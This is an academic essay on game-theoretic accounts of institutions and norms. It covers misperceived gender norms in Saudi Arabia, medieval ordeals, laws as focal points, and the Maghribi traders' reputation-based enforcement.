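The economist Timur Kuran argued that norms and regimes can last for a long time even when most people privately think them wrong, because people who fear disapproval hide their real opinions, a practice he called preference falsification, and so mislead one another. If he is right, a norm can last without most people believing it is legitimate. One of his cases was the late Soviet regime, which many people opposed while believing that others supported it.

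In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott tested a similar idea in Saudi Arabia, where few wives worked outside the home and husbands usually had the final word on whether they did. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average each knew about half of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many of the others in the room agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. Their average guess was 63%, and 72% of them guessed too low.

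The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Among men who had not seen the figure, 23.5% chose the service, compared with 32.0% of those who had. The effect came mainly from men who had guessed too low, whose sign-up rate rose from 21.4% to 33.5%. However, the difference in effect between them and the other men was not statistically significant. The effect was just as large among men who already approved of women working, so persuading opponents cannot fully explain it.

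Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men and reached about three-quarters of them. In the informed group, 16.2% had wives who had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8% in the uninformed group. The share whose wives had interviewed for one was 5.8% in the informed group and 1.1% in the uninformed group. The share whose wives worked outside the home was 9.4% and 7.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. In a separate trial, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. Telling some of them how many Saudi men approved of women working outside the home raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%.

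Bursztyn and colleagues measured beliefs about approval, not about conduct. The men already knew that few wives went out to work. The figure presumably changed their view of how neighbours would react if their own wives did, which is a belief about punishment through gossip or lost respect. Most men thought the restriction wrong, and it lasted partly because they expected others to enforce it, so the results count against legitimacy as a requirement and in favour of expected sanctions.

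The Saudi men may also have been wrong about how their neighbours would react. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, players are right about one another's strategies, including how others would respond to a violation. If the neighbours would not have objected, the men were acting on a mistaken belief that persisted because few of them tested it. Greif's chapter notes that game theorists have a weaker concept for this, the self-confirming equilibrium, in which players may hold any belief that what they observe does not contradict. But neighbours who privately approved might still have joined in the gossip for fear of seeming lax, in which case the men's expectation was correct. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because nobody recorded how neighbours treated the families concerned. Either way, an equilibrium account of such norms has to allow for expectations that nobody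 has tested.

Researchers disagree about how often norms rest on such errors. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, found misperceptions in national surveys across 60 countries, though the pattern of misperceptions varied with gender equality. But Iversen, Barooah and colleagues (2026), in *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?*, found only small average errors among men and women from 903 rural households in Bangladesh. Support for women working outside the home really was much lower there than support for women working from home, and people who held the liberal view tended to overestimate how many shared it. Iversen and colleagues conclude that cheap efforts to correct beliefs would not be effective in rural Bangladesh.

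Even in Saudi Arabia, correcting a mistaken belief can have side effects. *A Family of Norms* (Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang, 2023) found that students there also underestimated support for women working, and that correcting the error worsened one of their related beliefs about how women's work affects family life and children.

### Ordeals and false beliefs about the world

Medieval courts sometimes tried suspects by ordeal. The accused plunged a hand into boiling water, and the court took an unscalded hand as a sign that God had protected an innocent person. *Ordeals* (Leeson 2012) argues that the procedure sorted the guilty from the innocent fairly accurately because people believed in it. Guilty believers refused the ordeal because they expected God to expose them, while innocent believers accepted it because they expected to be unharmed. The priest could therefore infer that a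 suspect who was willing to undergo the test was innocent, and could adjust the test so that the suspect passed. This would explain why most people who went through ordeals were exonerated, when boiling water should have condemned nearly all of them.

Here the crucial expectation was about God, not about other people. On Leeson's account it was false, but nothing that happened in court would have shown a believer that. Innocent people put their hands in the water and came out unharmed, as they expected, and guilty people never tried. Greif describes the same pattern among the Aztecs, who believed that the world would end unless they shed human blood every evening, and so never skipped an evening.

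Mutual expectations still mattered, because the priest had to believe that the accused believed. According to Leeson's research, courts did not use ordeals on known unbelievers. But the participants could not all have known how the institution worked. The rule "God protects the innocent" could safely be common knowledge, but if everyone had also known that the priest cooled the water for anyone who volunteered, the guilty would have volunteered too, and the practice would have ended.

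Harwick (2020), in *Inside and Outside Perspectives on Institutions*, objects that Leeson shows why ordeals are stable among believers but not why people go on believing. A guilty unbeliever can pretend to believe, volunteer for the ordeal, and be acquitted. If unbelievers persistently do better, belief should decline, whether or not people choose what they believe. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants are guilty. If five of the guilty don't believe in the ordeal, they volunteer along with the 50 innocent defendants, and the priest acquits five criminals. If 25 don't believe, he acquits 25 criminals among 75 volunteers and can no longer infer much from a defendant's willingness. Burning heretics might discourage unbelief, but then one has to explain why anyone bothers to hunt them.

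The gap raised by the objection is real, though the process may work slowly. Unbelief gave this advantage only to people who committed crimes, came under suspicion and faced an ordeal, and most people never did. Belief in God also had sources outside the courts. Harwick concludes, much more broadly, that cooperation in any large group needs some people whose preferences differ from their objective payoffs, usually through something like superstition. This conclusion rests on models in which all members contribute to a common pot and nobody can withhold benefits from a shirker alone. It has less force where people deal in pairs and hear reliably about cheats, since they can then punish a cheat without losing anything themselves.

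To accommodate the ordeal, the equilibrium account must either allow expectations about gods and nature to be part of an institution, as Greif does, or limit the institution to the conduct of priests and defendants and treat the religious belief as a background condition that keeps it going. On either reading, the ordeal depends on what people expected to happen if they broke the pattern, whether or not that expectation was true.

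### Habits learned without reflection

Many people follow a convention without ever thinking about it. In the economist Peyton Young's 1993 model of adaptive play, they hardly need to. People from a large population meet at random. Before each encounter, a person looks at a sample of recent encounters, assumes the next partner will behave as people in the sample did, and chooses the best response. Occasionally someone makes a mistake or tries something different.

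In the stag hunt with samples of ten, a hunter joins if at least eight of the ten people in the sample joined, since seven would fall short of the threshold of 3/4. Once nearly everyone has been joining, the samples keep including enough joiners for hunters to continue, and a convention exists. Nobody has reasoned about anyone else's beliefs or needs to have heard of a rule. Hunting alone is the sturdier convention, because three desertions in a sample are enough to make a hunter give up joint hunting, while it takes eight joiners to make a hunter give up hunting alone. If mistakes are rare and independent, the population will spend most of its time hunting alone in the long run, although everyone would be better off hunting together.

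Greif objects that learning models often assume implausibly short-sighted players, who won't accept a short-term loss to experiment however much they could expect to gain. These players also learn only from their own observations, without the shared social rules that Greif emphasises. These are good reasons to doubt that these models describe how most institutions arise, but they don't show that an institution needs more reflective beliefs to continue. Greif himself regards institutionalization as complete when people follow the rules by habit and take them for granted.

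A belief in the relevant sense can therefore be a readiness to act on an expectation and to be surprised when it fails. A commuter who keeps right while thinking about dinner has no conscious opinion about oncoming traffic, but she would be surprised to meet a car on her side, and if it kept happening she would change how she drives. Someone who would keep right even after everyone else had switched to the left has a habit that doesn't depend on what others do. Animals can also have expectations this simple, and some biologists apply similar models to them.

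An equilibrium institution thus depends on people's expectations about what will happen if they conform or don't, usually because of what others will do. Enough people must hold these expectations firmly enough to make conforming their best choice. This is a weaker requirement than mutual belief, which strictly means that everyone holds the belief. Common belief, or something close to it, matters when people have to start or abandon a practice together. On this view, a law that everyone has read and considers legitimate still isn't an institution if neither the law nor people's respect for it gives them a reason to follow it.

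## Formal rules that are ignored and formal rules that work

Equilibrium theorists deny that an ignored law is an institution because of a general argument about how any law affects conduct. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Enacting a formal rule doesn't change what anyone is able to do, what results from any combination of actions, or how much people value those results.
2. It can therefore change conduct only by changing what people expect one another to do.
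3. New expectations last only if they are self-enforcing, for officials as well as citizens.
4. A formal rule is therefore an institution only when it is part of an equilibrium.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that an institution must make a lasting difference to conduct, which people who define institutions as rules need not accept. But if the first three claims are true, they limit what a legislature can achieve by passing a law, however one defines "institution".

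### What a new law changes

Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, defend the first claim by imagining a "Game of Life" that includes everyone and everything they could do in any circumstances. Physical facts alone determine the outcomes. If enough strong people try to lock a man up, they will succeed, whatever the law. A jailer can turn the key or refuse to, with or without a statute. A game's Nash equilibria depend only on the players' strategies, information and payoffs, and on the outcomes that follow. If a new law changes none of these, the set of equilibria does not change.

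One example is a law that everyone must pay 12.27% of their income in tax. People could pay that much without any such law, if tax collectors, judges and jailers all behaved as though it existed. Mailath and colleagues point out that officials have acted on laws that did not exist. During the Second World War, the United States imprisoned Japanese Americans and took their property without the due process that the Constitution guarantees, and the courts allowed it. For much of the twentieth century, in a large part of the country, a black man who told a white man what he thought of him might be hanged for it, and no jury would convict the killers. An outsider might have concluded that the law made such talk a capital offence.

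Laws can still matter, because people can make their conduct depend on what a legislature has announced. A taxpayer's strategy might be "pay 12.27% if Congress votes for it, otherwise pay nothing". In some equilibria everyone responds to Congress's votes in this way, and in others everyone ignores them. Mailath and colleagues treat laws as "cheap talk", the game theorists' term for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoffs. They define authority as the ability to make something happen by saying so, given how other people will respond. A frail Mafia boss has authority because the man he orders to commit a murder expects the rest of the gang to kill him if he refuses.

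In *The republic of beliefs* (2018), the economist Basu likewise treats politicians, judges and bureaucrats as players with their own interests. In the simplest model, two citizens each choose between A and B. An official either looks away or fines anyone who chooses B, which costs that person 2. The last number in each cell is the official's payoff.

| | Official looks away | Official fines B |
|---|---|---|
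| **Both choose A** | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| **One chooses A, the other B** | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| **Both choose B** | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

When the official looks away, the citizens are in a prisoner's dilemma. In this model the official could always have imposed fines, so both columns existed before the statute against B. The usual economic analysis of law would instead treat the statute as replacing the left column with the right one. It is a Nash equilibrium for both citizens to choose B while the official looks away, and another for both to choose A while the official is prepared to fine B. On Basu's account, the statute makes people expect the second equilibrium instead of the first.

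The better equilibrium is fragile because the official's threat to fine can be as empty as the owner's threat to punish a thief. Once a citizen has chosen B, the official gets 1 from fining and 2 from not fining. The equilibrium therefore holds only if the official chooses without first seeing what the citizens do, or if someone else gives the official a reason to impose the fine. The second condition raises the problem of who guards the guardians.

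The second claim is too narrow because a law can also change what people believe about the world. A ban on a food additive, for example, may convince shoppers that it is poisonous, and they will then avoid it whatever anyone else does. Mailath and colleagues set aside cases in which a law gives people new information.

### Ignored, half-ignored and forgotten

Greif and Kingston observe that drivers in Massachusetts widely ignore the highway speed limit of 65 mph, and that the police sometimes stop cars going 85 but never cars going 68. They argue that saying drivers and police follow an informal rule with a higher limit, perhaps 75, only names the behaviour that needs explaining.

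Hindriks and Guala sketch an explanation based on incentives, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose a driver values each extra mile per hour at 50 cents a trip and a ticket costs $200. The chance of a ticket is zero at 70 mph, 1% at 75 and 10% at 85. Compared with driving at 65, the driver gains $2.50 at 70 and $3 at 75 but loses $10 at 85, so 75 is the best of these speeds. The police also have a reason to leave such drivers alone, because an officer ticketing a car at 68 can't chase one at 85. If nearly everyone kept to 65, however, a car at 75 would stand out and officers could easily spare the time to stop it, so traffic could be slower under the same statute.

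Most drivers break the speed limit, but it still affects them. If the legislature abolished the limit, a judge might throw out a ticket for driving at 85, and drivers who expected that would go faster. A formal rule can therefore be part of an equilibrium even if few people comply with it. Finding out whether a rule is part of one requires asking what people would do without it.

By that test the French trouser ban had no effect in 2009. Its legal history complicates the example, though. Hindriks and Guala date the ban to 1799, but the Paris prefect of police issued the order in November 1800, and it required women to get a permit to dress as men. In January 2013 the minister for women's rights, Najat Vallaud-Belkacem, stated that the constitutional principle of equality between the sexes had already implicitly repealed it. If she was right, the ban had ceased to be valid law long before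 2009, and someone who thinks that institutions are rules can agree that it was not an institution by then. Legal validity is also hard to define. The economist Rasmusen asks whether a rule is still law if an authority has prescribed it but nobody recognises it as binding or enforces it, and he doubts that any definition of law will be fully satisfactory.

Connecticut's old ban on contraceptives was legally valid, but according to Mailath and colleagues, shops sold contraceptives openly, no official intervened and virtually everyone ignored the law. Their description fits shops but not birth-control clinics. In 1961 the state prosecuted Estelle Griswold and Lee Buxton, who had opened a clinic in New Haven, and a court fined them $100 each. Their appeal led the US Supreme Court to strike down the ban in 1965. The statute had little practical effect on pharmacists but exposed anyone who ran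 a clinic to prosecution, so whether it was an institution depends on whose conduct is in question.

### Announcements that work

Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967 is the clearest example of a law that moved a whole country from one equilibrium to another. Swedes had driven on the left, although most of their cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. Drivers from neighbouring countries were also used to the right. Hindriks (2021), in *Institutions and their strength*, reports that both facts caused accidents. The change was widely unpopular, and more than four-fifths of voters had rejected it in a 1955 referendum. Yet on 3 September 1967 almost everyone switched sides, and for six weeks there were fewer accidents than before.

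Learning that the right was safer would not have made Swedish drivers switch, since anyone who switched a day early would have driven into oncoming traffic. The authorities ran a large information campaign, which Hindriks regards as the crucial step. Through it, people learned when to switch and that everyone else had been told too. The authorities also moved bus stops and changed road signs, so the switch took more than an announcement. But the change was easy to legislate, because nobody wanted to keep driving on the left once others had switched.

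Although most legal disputes have a winner and a loser, both parties may want to avoid some outcomes, such as a fight or a ruinous lawsuit. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a broken traffic light at a busy junction, where a bystander steps into the road and starts directing the cars. Each driver would like to go first, but a driver told to stop has reason to expect the other to go, and so stops. The bystander has made one equilibrium a focal point, a solution that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. The legal scholar Richard McAdams argues that laws often work this way, apart from any effect of penalties or respect for the law.

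The political scientist John Carey argued in *Parchment, Equilibria, and Institutions* (2000) that formal rules are only "parchment", but writing them down helps politicians form shared expectations about one another. For example, a written limit on presidential terms sets the date after which a president has overstayed. Opponents who would each be afraid to protest alone then know when the others are likely to join them.

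Some laws change behavior even though nobody goes to court over them. Greif and Kingston cite work by Gani Aldashev and colleagues on how formal law shifts custom by changing what people could get if they left an informal arrangement. Suppose that custom gives a widow 20 out of an estate of 100, and a new law entitles her to 50. Going to court would cost her 15, leaving her with 35. Her husband's family knows this, so it offers her 35 and she accepts. No case reaches a judge, and an outsider might think people were ignoring the law. But the family makes the offer only because it expects a judge to apply the law.

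*Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler 2008) also lists conditions under which a law will fail as a focal point. People may not have heard of the law or may interpret it differently, the parties may have no common interest in avoiding any outcome, or an old practice may stand out more than the new law. Someone with a new legal right may not sue if a lawsuit costs more than the right is worth, and if everyone expects this, the old practice continues.

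### Laboratory tests

Outside the laboratory, the effect of an announcement is hard to separate from the effects of penalties and respect for the law. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, therefore used a Hawk/Dove game with no penalties or mention of law. Each player either insists (Hawk) or gives way (Dove). Payoffs are in dollars.

| | B gives way | B insists |
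|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **A insists** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

In each of the two equilibria where nobody randomises, one player insists and the other gives way. Players who can't tell which equilibrium to expect may end up choosing at random, which earns each of them 50 cents on average. If both follow a public signal that picks the winner at random, they each earn $1 on average. Following the signal is a correlated equilibrium, since a player who expects the other to insist does better by giving way. But the player told to give way gets nothing in that round and may be tempted to ignore the signal.

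The 103 students who took part met in groups of 10 to 14. Eight of them served as leaders, and the rest played about nine rounds, each against a different, anonymous partner. In some sessions the experimenter spun a spinner before each round to point to one of the two equilibria. In others a leader, who had either won a random draw or scored highest in a quiz, wrote a recommendation on the blackboard. The players did not know that the researchers had chosen the leaders' recommendations. The researchers told everyone they were free to ignore the message.

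| Source of the message | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen at random | 74% |
| Leader chosen by quiz | 76% |

The 51% is how often players who saw no message made the choice it would have recommended. All three kinds of message had a statistically significant effect. Players were less willing to follow advice to insist than advice to give way, but the messages increased the frequency of both choices by about the same amount. McAdams and Nadler also asked players how fair their partners had been. Players saw insisting as fair only when the message had recommended it, so even an arbitrary signal affected what they thought others were entitled to do. Each treatment had only two sessions, though, so something peculiar to one group could have influenced the figures.

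Their later study did mention law, but the choices were hypothetical. In an online survey, 361 people imagined a quarrel over a cat that someone had stolen from them and sold to an innocent buyer. All of them read that the police and the courts would do nothing, and some also read that the law favored the buyer. In one version, both parties did worst if both insisted on having the cat, because the person looking after it would send it to a distant shelter that might destroy it. The other version was a prisoner's dilemma, in which insisting was the better choice whatever the buyer did. McAdams and Nadler reasoned that respect for the law could affect people in both versions, but that the law could act as a focal point only in the first, where the parties had a reason to coordinate. A second experiment gave 92 law students a similar choice about a contract, where the law only supplied a default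 term that the parties could replace. The figures show how many people insisted on having their own way.

| | No law mentioned | Law favours the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, coordination version | 44% | 27% |
| Cat, prisoner's dilemma | 66% | 64% |
| Contract, coordination version | 72% | 42% |
| Contract, prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 78% |

The law made a bigger difference in the coordination versions of both stories. That gap was statistically significant in the contract story but not in the cat story (p = 0.12), so McAdams and Nadler overstate their results when they write that both experiments confirm the theory. Among people who said they had chosen what they deserved, the law made almost no difference in either version of the cat story.

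Bohnet and Cooter (2003), in *Expressive Law*, tested a "penalty" that was too weak to deter anyone who cared only about money. According to McAdams and Nadler, players in the coordination game who chose the less cooperative option had a 10% chance of losing 200 cents, but the researchers also paid them 20 cents more for that option, which cancelled the average loss. Announcing the penalty moved groups in this game to the equilibrium that was better for everyone, and the effect was stronger when fewer people had to cooperate to tip the group toward that equilibrium. It changed nothing in a prisoner's dilemma or a "crowding" game, where each player had one best choice regardless of what the others did. McAdams and Nadler point out two weaknesses in the experiment. Cautious players might have disliked the small risk of a large fine, and players may have guessed what the researchers wanted because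 the instructions used the word "punished".

Where a rule comes from also matters. In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) had people in groups of three decide how much to pay into a common fund, although each person did better by paying nothing. A fine too small to change this had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions were three times as high when a group had voted for it. A person who plans to pay nothing is better off without the fine, so a vote in favour suggests an intention to contribute, and people tended to contribute if they expected many others to. Groups that adopted the fine may also have had more cooperative members from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of the vote.

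Announcements had the most effect where a person's best choice depended on what others did. These results fit the claim that an announcement works mainly by changing what people expect of one another. How strong the effect is outside such games remains uncertain. In an experiment by Vincent Crawford and colleagues, players had only the names of the options to help them coordinate. When the two sides' payoffs from coordinating differed by as little as 2%, players in some games matched less often than if they had chosen at random. An explicit message from a third party seems to be more robust than a suggestive name, but few legal disputes have stakes as low as $2.

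### Laws that conflict with norms

A law can also start with some support and then lose it. In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson model a law whose enforcement depends partly on private individuals reporting one another. People meet in pairs and prefer to behave much as their partners do. The law sets an upper limit on some harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion. People who obey it have a reason to report a partner who breaks it, but lawbreakers do not report, so breaking the law becomes safer as more people do it.

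Suppose that a lawbreaker who is reported loses 3 units, and that people expect 60% of their partners to obey a new law and report anyone who doesn't. The expected penalty for breaking the law is then 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If the law is mild and obeying it means losing 1 unit, people obey. If it is strict and obeying it means losing 2, they break it, and as more of them do so the expected penalty falls further, until almost nobody reports anyone. But a legislature that starts with the mild law may be able to tighten it later. Once nearly everyone obeys, the expected penalty is close to 3, which is enough to support the strict law if people still expect one another to obey.

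Acemoglu and Jackson reach the same conclusion in the full model. A law that strongly conflicts with prevailing norms may backfire, while tightening the law gradually can change the norms. This supports the claim that new expectations last only if they are self-enforcing. The strict law raised people's expectations of one another, but not enough to make obedience worthwhile.

### Officials, budgets and powers

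Mailath and colleagues hold that laws leave the game unchanged, even though a statute can set up an agency, give it a budget and authorise it to search homes. They would say that each of these changes consists in what people do after the vote. Treasury clerks transfer the money, recruits report for work, and householders open their doors because they expect the police to break the doors down otherwise. All of these people could have done the same without the statute. If the clerks never send the money, the agency exists in law but can't operate.

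The reply is sound for a game that includes everybody, but nobody can work with a game of that size. An economist who studies how factories respond to pollution inspectors has to leave out the treasury clerks, and in that smaller game the statute does change the payoffs. Equilibrium theorists can accept this as long as the clerks' behaviour is dependable. A law can also change the physical situation over time. Once the state has built prisons and put up speed cameras, later governments start with different means from earlier ones, though people still had to build these things and must operate them.

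Ordinary citizens can enforce a law without officials. In Hadfield and Weingast's account, citizens punish offenders themselves, for example by refusing to deal with them. The law gives citizens a shared standard of what deserves punishment, so they shun the same offenders instead of each acting on a private opinion.

### Obedience from duty

Some people obey a law because it is the law. Mailath and colleagues concede that passing a law can make people feel guilty about an act that did not trouble them before, and they leave such cases out of their analysis. If guilt counts as part of a person's payoff, a new law can change payoffs directly, so the first step of the argument is not true in general. Hindriks criticises equilibrium theories for missing this motive when they explain norms only by sanctions. His example is Singapore, which banned chewing gum in 1992 and imposed heavy fines for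 littering. He argues that people complied at first because of the fines but later took pride in keeping the city clean. Nadler (2017) adds that the groups people identify with help shape their motives for complying.

A sense of duty often depends on what others do. Many people will pay a tax willingly as long as they think most others are paying, and Tyran and Feld's voters behaved in much this way. This kind of duty fits easily into an equilibrium account. Unconditional duty doesn't depend on expectations about others, and if enough people feel it, that alone can sustain a law. A few such people can also lead others to obey. If 30 people in a town of 100 obey a new rule out of duty, and the other 70 will obey whenever at least 30 others do, everyone ends up obeying.

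It is unclear how common unconditional duty is. Mentioning the law made little difference in McAdams and Nadler's prisoner's dilemmas, but they had deliberately chosen situations where the law would have little legitimacy. The argument still holds in a weaker form. A new law can change conduct through information, conscience or expectations about other people, but penalties always depend on what other people will do.

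### Weak institutions

According to an Italian saying, traffic lights are instructions in Milan, suggestions in Rome and decorations in Naples. Hindriks sees such differences in compliance as a problem for equilibrium theories. If an institution is whatever people regularly do, widespread littering in a park that forbids it is just another regularity, and the theory leaves out that people are falling short of a standard. He instead defines an institution as a practice governed by a social norm. A norm governs a practice if it makes people more inclined to comply, even if not enough to change what they do.

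Hindriks offers two measures of how strong an institution is. The first is for rules that people are tempted to break. Let c be the payoff from complying when others comply, and d the larger payoff from being the only one to break the rule. The weight of the norm, w, is the sum of two motives: δₙ, which comes from caring about the norm itself, and δₛ, which comes from the expected sanction. People comply if w is at least slightly more than d − c, and the strength of the institution is roughly

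w / (d − c) = (δₙ + δₛ) / (d − c).

For example, suppose cheating in an exam is worth 20 to a student and honesty is worth 10, so the temptation is 10. At one university, the expected sanction for breaking the honour code counts for 4 and the code itself counts for 2. The strength is 6/10 = 0.6, and cheating is widespread. At another university, the sanction also counts for 4 but the code counts for 8. The strength there is 12/10 = 1.2, which is more than enough for students to comply.

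Hindriks's second measure is for conventions, where people mainly need to know what others will do. A convention's strength is the share of people expected to conform divided by the share at which conforming becomes worthwhile. In the driving game the second share is one half, so if drivers expect 95% of others to keep right, the strength is 1.9. When the strength is below 1, people start to leave the convention, which lowers expectations further. Hindriks therefore expects few conventions to stay moderately weak for long.

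An equilibrium theorist can accept that compliance and influence can both come in degrees. The speed limit in Massachusetts has little compliance but a good deal of influence. Hindriks and the equilibrium theorist disagree about a case like the first university, if all its students are alike. All of them cheat, as they would without the honour code, but they feel some pull to be honest. For Hindriks, the code is a weak institution. On Greif's definition, it isn't one as far as cheating is concerned, because it generates no regularity of behaviour. Hindriks's measure is useful on either view, since the university can use it to work out that a further sanction of a little over 4 would stop the cheating.

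The measure is limited because it treats the expected sanction as a fixed number. Suppose only honest students report cheats at the second university. When most students are honest, the sanction counts for 4 and the code has a strength of 1.2. If cheating became common, few would report it, and the sanction might count for only 1. The strength would then fall to 9/10 = 0.9, and cheating would continue. The same code can therefore be strong or weak among students with the same consciences, depending on what they expect of one another.

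## The Maghribi traders and cooperation without courts

If shared expectations are what make an institution, one should be able to exist with very little formal law. The best-known candidate comes from the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Historians call them Maghribi because they or their families came from the Maghreb, the Muslim lands west of Egypt. Most of the evidence about them comes from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom in a synagogue in Fustat (Old Cairo) where people left old papers that might contain the name of God. Many ordinary business papers ended up there too. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents connected with the traders, mostly letters between merchants and their agents.

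A merchant in Fustat with goods to sell in Palermo could avoid a long voyage by having an agent there sell them for him. But he couldn't watch the sale, so the agent might neglect the goods, disappear with them, or report a lower price than he got and keep the difference. A merchant who expected this would not send the goods, and both men would lose a profitable deal.

### What keeps an agent honest

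Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, modelled merchants who keep an agent honest by making his position worth more to him than anything he could steal. All agents in the model are equally ready to cheat if it pays. After each round a merchant can keep his agent or hire another, and sometimes the two part through no fault of either, such as when trade routes shift. The wage that keeps an agent honest depends on how other merchants would treat him if he cheated.

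Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose an agent can take 100 by cheating instead of earning his wage, gives the next round a weight of 0.9, and earns nothing when out of work. An honest agent has a one-in-five chance of losing his position by accident each round. An agent who is out of work but has a good name has an even chance of finding a new position each round. Let W be the wage, V the value to an agent of having a position, and U the value of looking for one. Then

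V = W + 0.9(0.8V + 0.2U) and U = 0.5V + 0.5 × 0.9U.

Solving these gives U ≈ 0.91V and V ≈ 8.6W. If only the victim refuses to hire a cheat again, the cheat takes 100 and then looks for work like anyone else. Honesty pays only if V ≥ 100 + 0.9U, so V must be at least 550 and the wage at least 64. If no merchant will hire a known cheat, he gets 100 and nothing afterwards. V then needs to be only 100, so a wage of about 12 is enough.

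| Who refuses to hire a cheat | Lowest wage that keeps an agent honest |
|---|---|
| Only the victim | 64 |
| Half of all merchants | 38 |
| All merchants | 12 |

A merchant who values an agent's help at 30 would hire an agent in the third case but not in the first two.

In the model, even a merchant whom the cheat never harmed prefers to hire an agent with a good name, because a known cheat has less to lose and must be paid more to stay honest. If the cheat loses this position too, nobody else will hire him, so at wage W the position is worth only V = W + 0.9 × 0.8V to him. He needs a wage of 28 to stay honest, while an agent with a good name needs 12. This difference is the merchant's only reason for refusing the cheat, since all agents are alike in character and nobody punishes a merchant who employs a cheat.

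That reasoning works only if the merchant expects the others to refuse as well. If he expects them to hire cheats as readily as anyone else, a cheat's prospects are as good as an honest agent's, so both cost 64 to hire and the merchant has no reason to prefer either. The same payoffs therefore support two equilibria. Greif uses "collectivist belief" for the expectation that merchants in general will refuse, and "individualist belief" for the expectation that only people close to the victim will react.

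*The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) reports that about three-quarters of the Maghribis' agency relations were "formal friendships", in which traders handled each other's goods without pay. An agent's reward was the help he could expect in return. *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (Harbord 2006) reworked the model to include these friendships.

### Five disputes

Greif's direct evidence that traders punished people who had not harmed them personally consists mainly of five episodes in the letters. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reread all five and concluded that none showed a coalition of the kind he described.

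In 1055 Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, complained that people were accusing him of taking a Maghribi elder's money and that his correspondent in Alexandria was ashamed to receive his letters. Greif wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with him. Edwards and Ogilvie objected that the letter mentions no merchants in Sicily, that the rumours had spread about 315 miles at most, and that within four years Abun was again doing business with the one man known to have stopped writing to him. They also thought that someone had accused him in a court of law. Greif replied that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather, and that Abun wrote in another letter that nobody in the region would go into business with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg concluded that Abun cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his network. On this evidence,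 the rumours harmed him among people he had not cheated, but the claim about Sicily is an inference from where his correspondent's relatives lived.

In the second episode, Khalluf ben Musa in Palermo sold a partner's pepper cheaply, later got a better price for his own, and shared the gain, although the law did not require it. He was planning to reduce his dealings with this partner, so Greif infers that he was protecting his reputation with everyone else. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to end a difficult partnership smoothly. Khalluf's letter is consistent with either motive. But he also wrote in it that he would never have entered the partnership if he had listened to what people said. He had evidently heard bad reports of the man and worked with him anyway, which is awkward for Greif's account.

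The most informative case involves Yahya ben Musa, a Tunisian trader. Around 1040, a merchant in Fustat accused him of keeping money from a sale. Yahya complained that people had become hostile and that his late father's debtors were withholding what they owed the estate. These debtors had no part in the quarrel, so this looks like punishment by third parties. But Edwards and Ogilvie point out that the hostility began when a power of attorney arrived from Egypt, and that a judge then calmed things down. Greif answers that the accuser had already gone to court several times without getting his money, and had threatened to make Yahya's conduct known to Jewish communities "in east and west". The power of attorney seems to have mattered because of how other traders reacted to it, much as a new statute can matter through the expectations it creates.

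The other two letters are more ambiguous. A trader in Tunisia complained that letters condemning him had reached everyone, and a trader in Palermo defended an agent there because the quarrel worried all of them. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that the first trader's troubles were known in only two cities, and that the agent represented many merchants, who would naturally worry about his good name.

Edwards and Ogilvie also doubt that news could travel quickly or accurately enough for collective punishment. For example, two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a full year after his death. Traders often denied the rumours about them. A merchant might also gain from a false accusation, since a cheat could regain his standing by paying compensation. Greif's original model leaves out this possibility because only agents can cheat in it. The objection about speed is weaker, because merchants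 only need to find out about an agent before they hire him, and the threat of punishment can work without the news reaching all of them.

### The contrast with Genoa

Five episodes can't show how a whole community did business, and few are likely to be found because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. Greif therefore also compared the Maghribis with the traders of twelfth-century Genoa, who, he argued, relied on courts and on each merchant's own dealings with his agent. He worked out how trade should differ under the two kinds of expectation, then checked the records for those differences.

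If everyone punishes cheats, the best agents should be people who also trade on their own account. Other traders hold some of such an agent's capital and can withhold it if he cheats, as Yahya's debtors did. In Greif's count, 71% of the Maghribis who appear repeatedly in the records acted as both merchants and agents, compared with 21% of the Genoese.

Outsiders should also be rare among the agents. A Muslim agent whom no other Maghribi is likely to hire has no more to lose within the group than a known cheat, so in the figures above he too costs 28 instead of 12. Muslims made up 2% of the agents in Greif's sample. In Genoa, between 1155 and 1164, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18% of the total that went abroad through agents. Religious hostility probably doesn't explain the Maghribi figure, since Jews and Muslims cooperated freely in other kinds of business. Edwards and Ogilvie cite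 many dealings with Muslims, including those of one merchant who, according to the historian Norman Stillman, had "a whole army of Jewish and Muslim agents". Greif checked their references and found 6 Muslim agents and partners, or 10 at most, among at least 550 associates.

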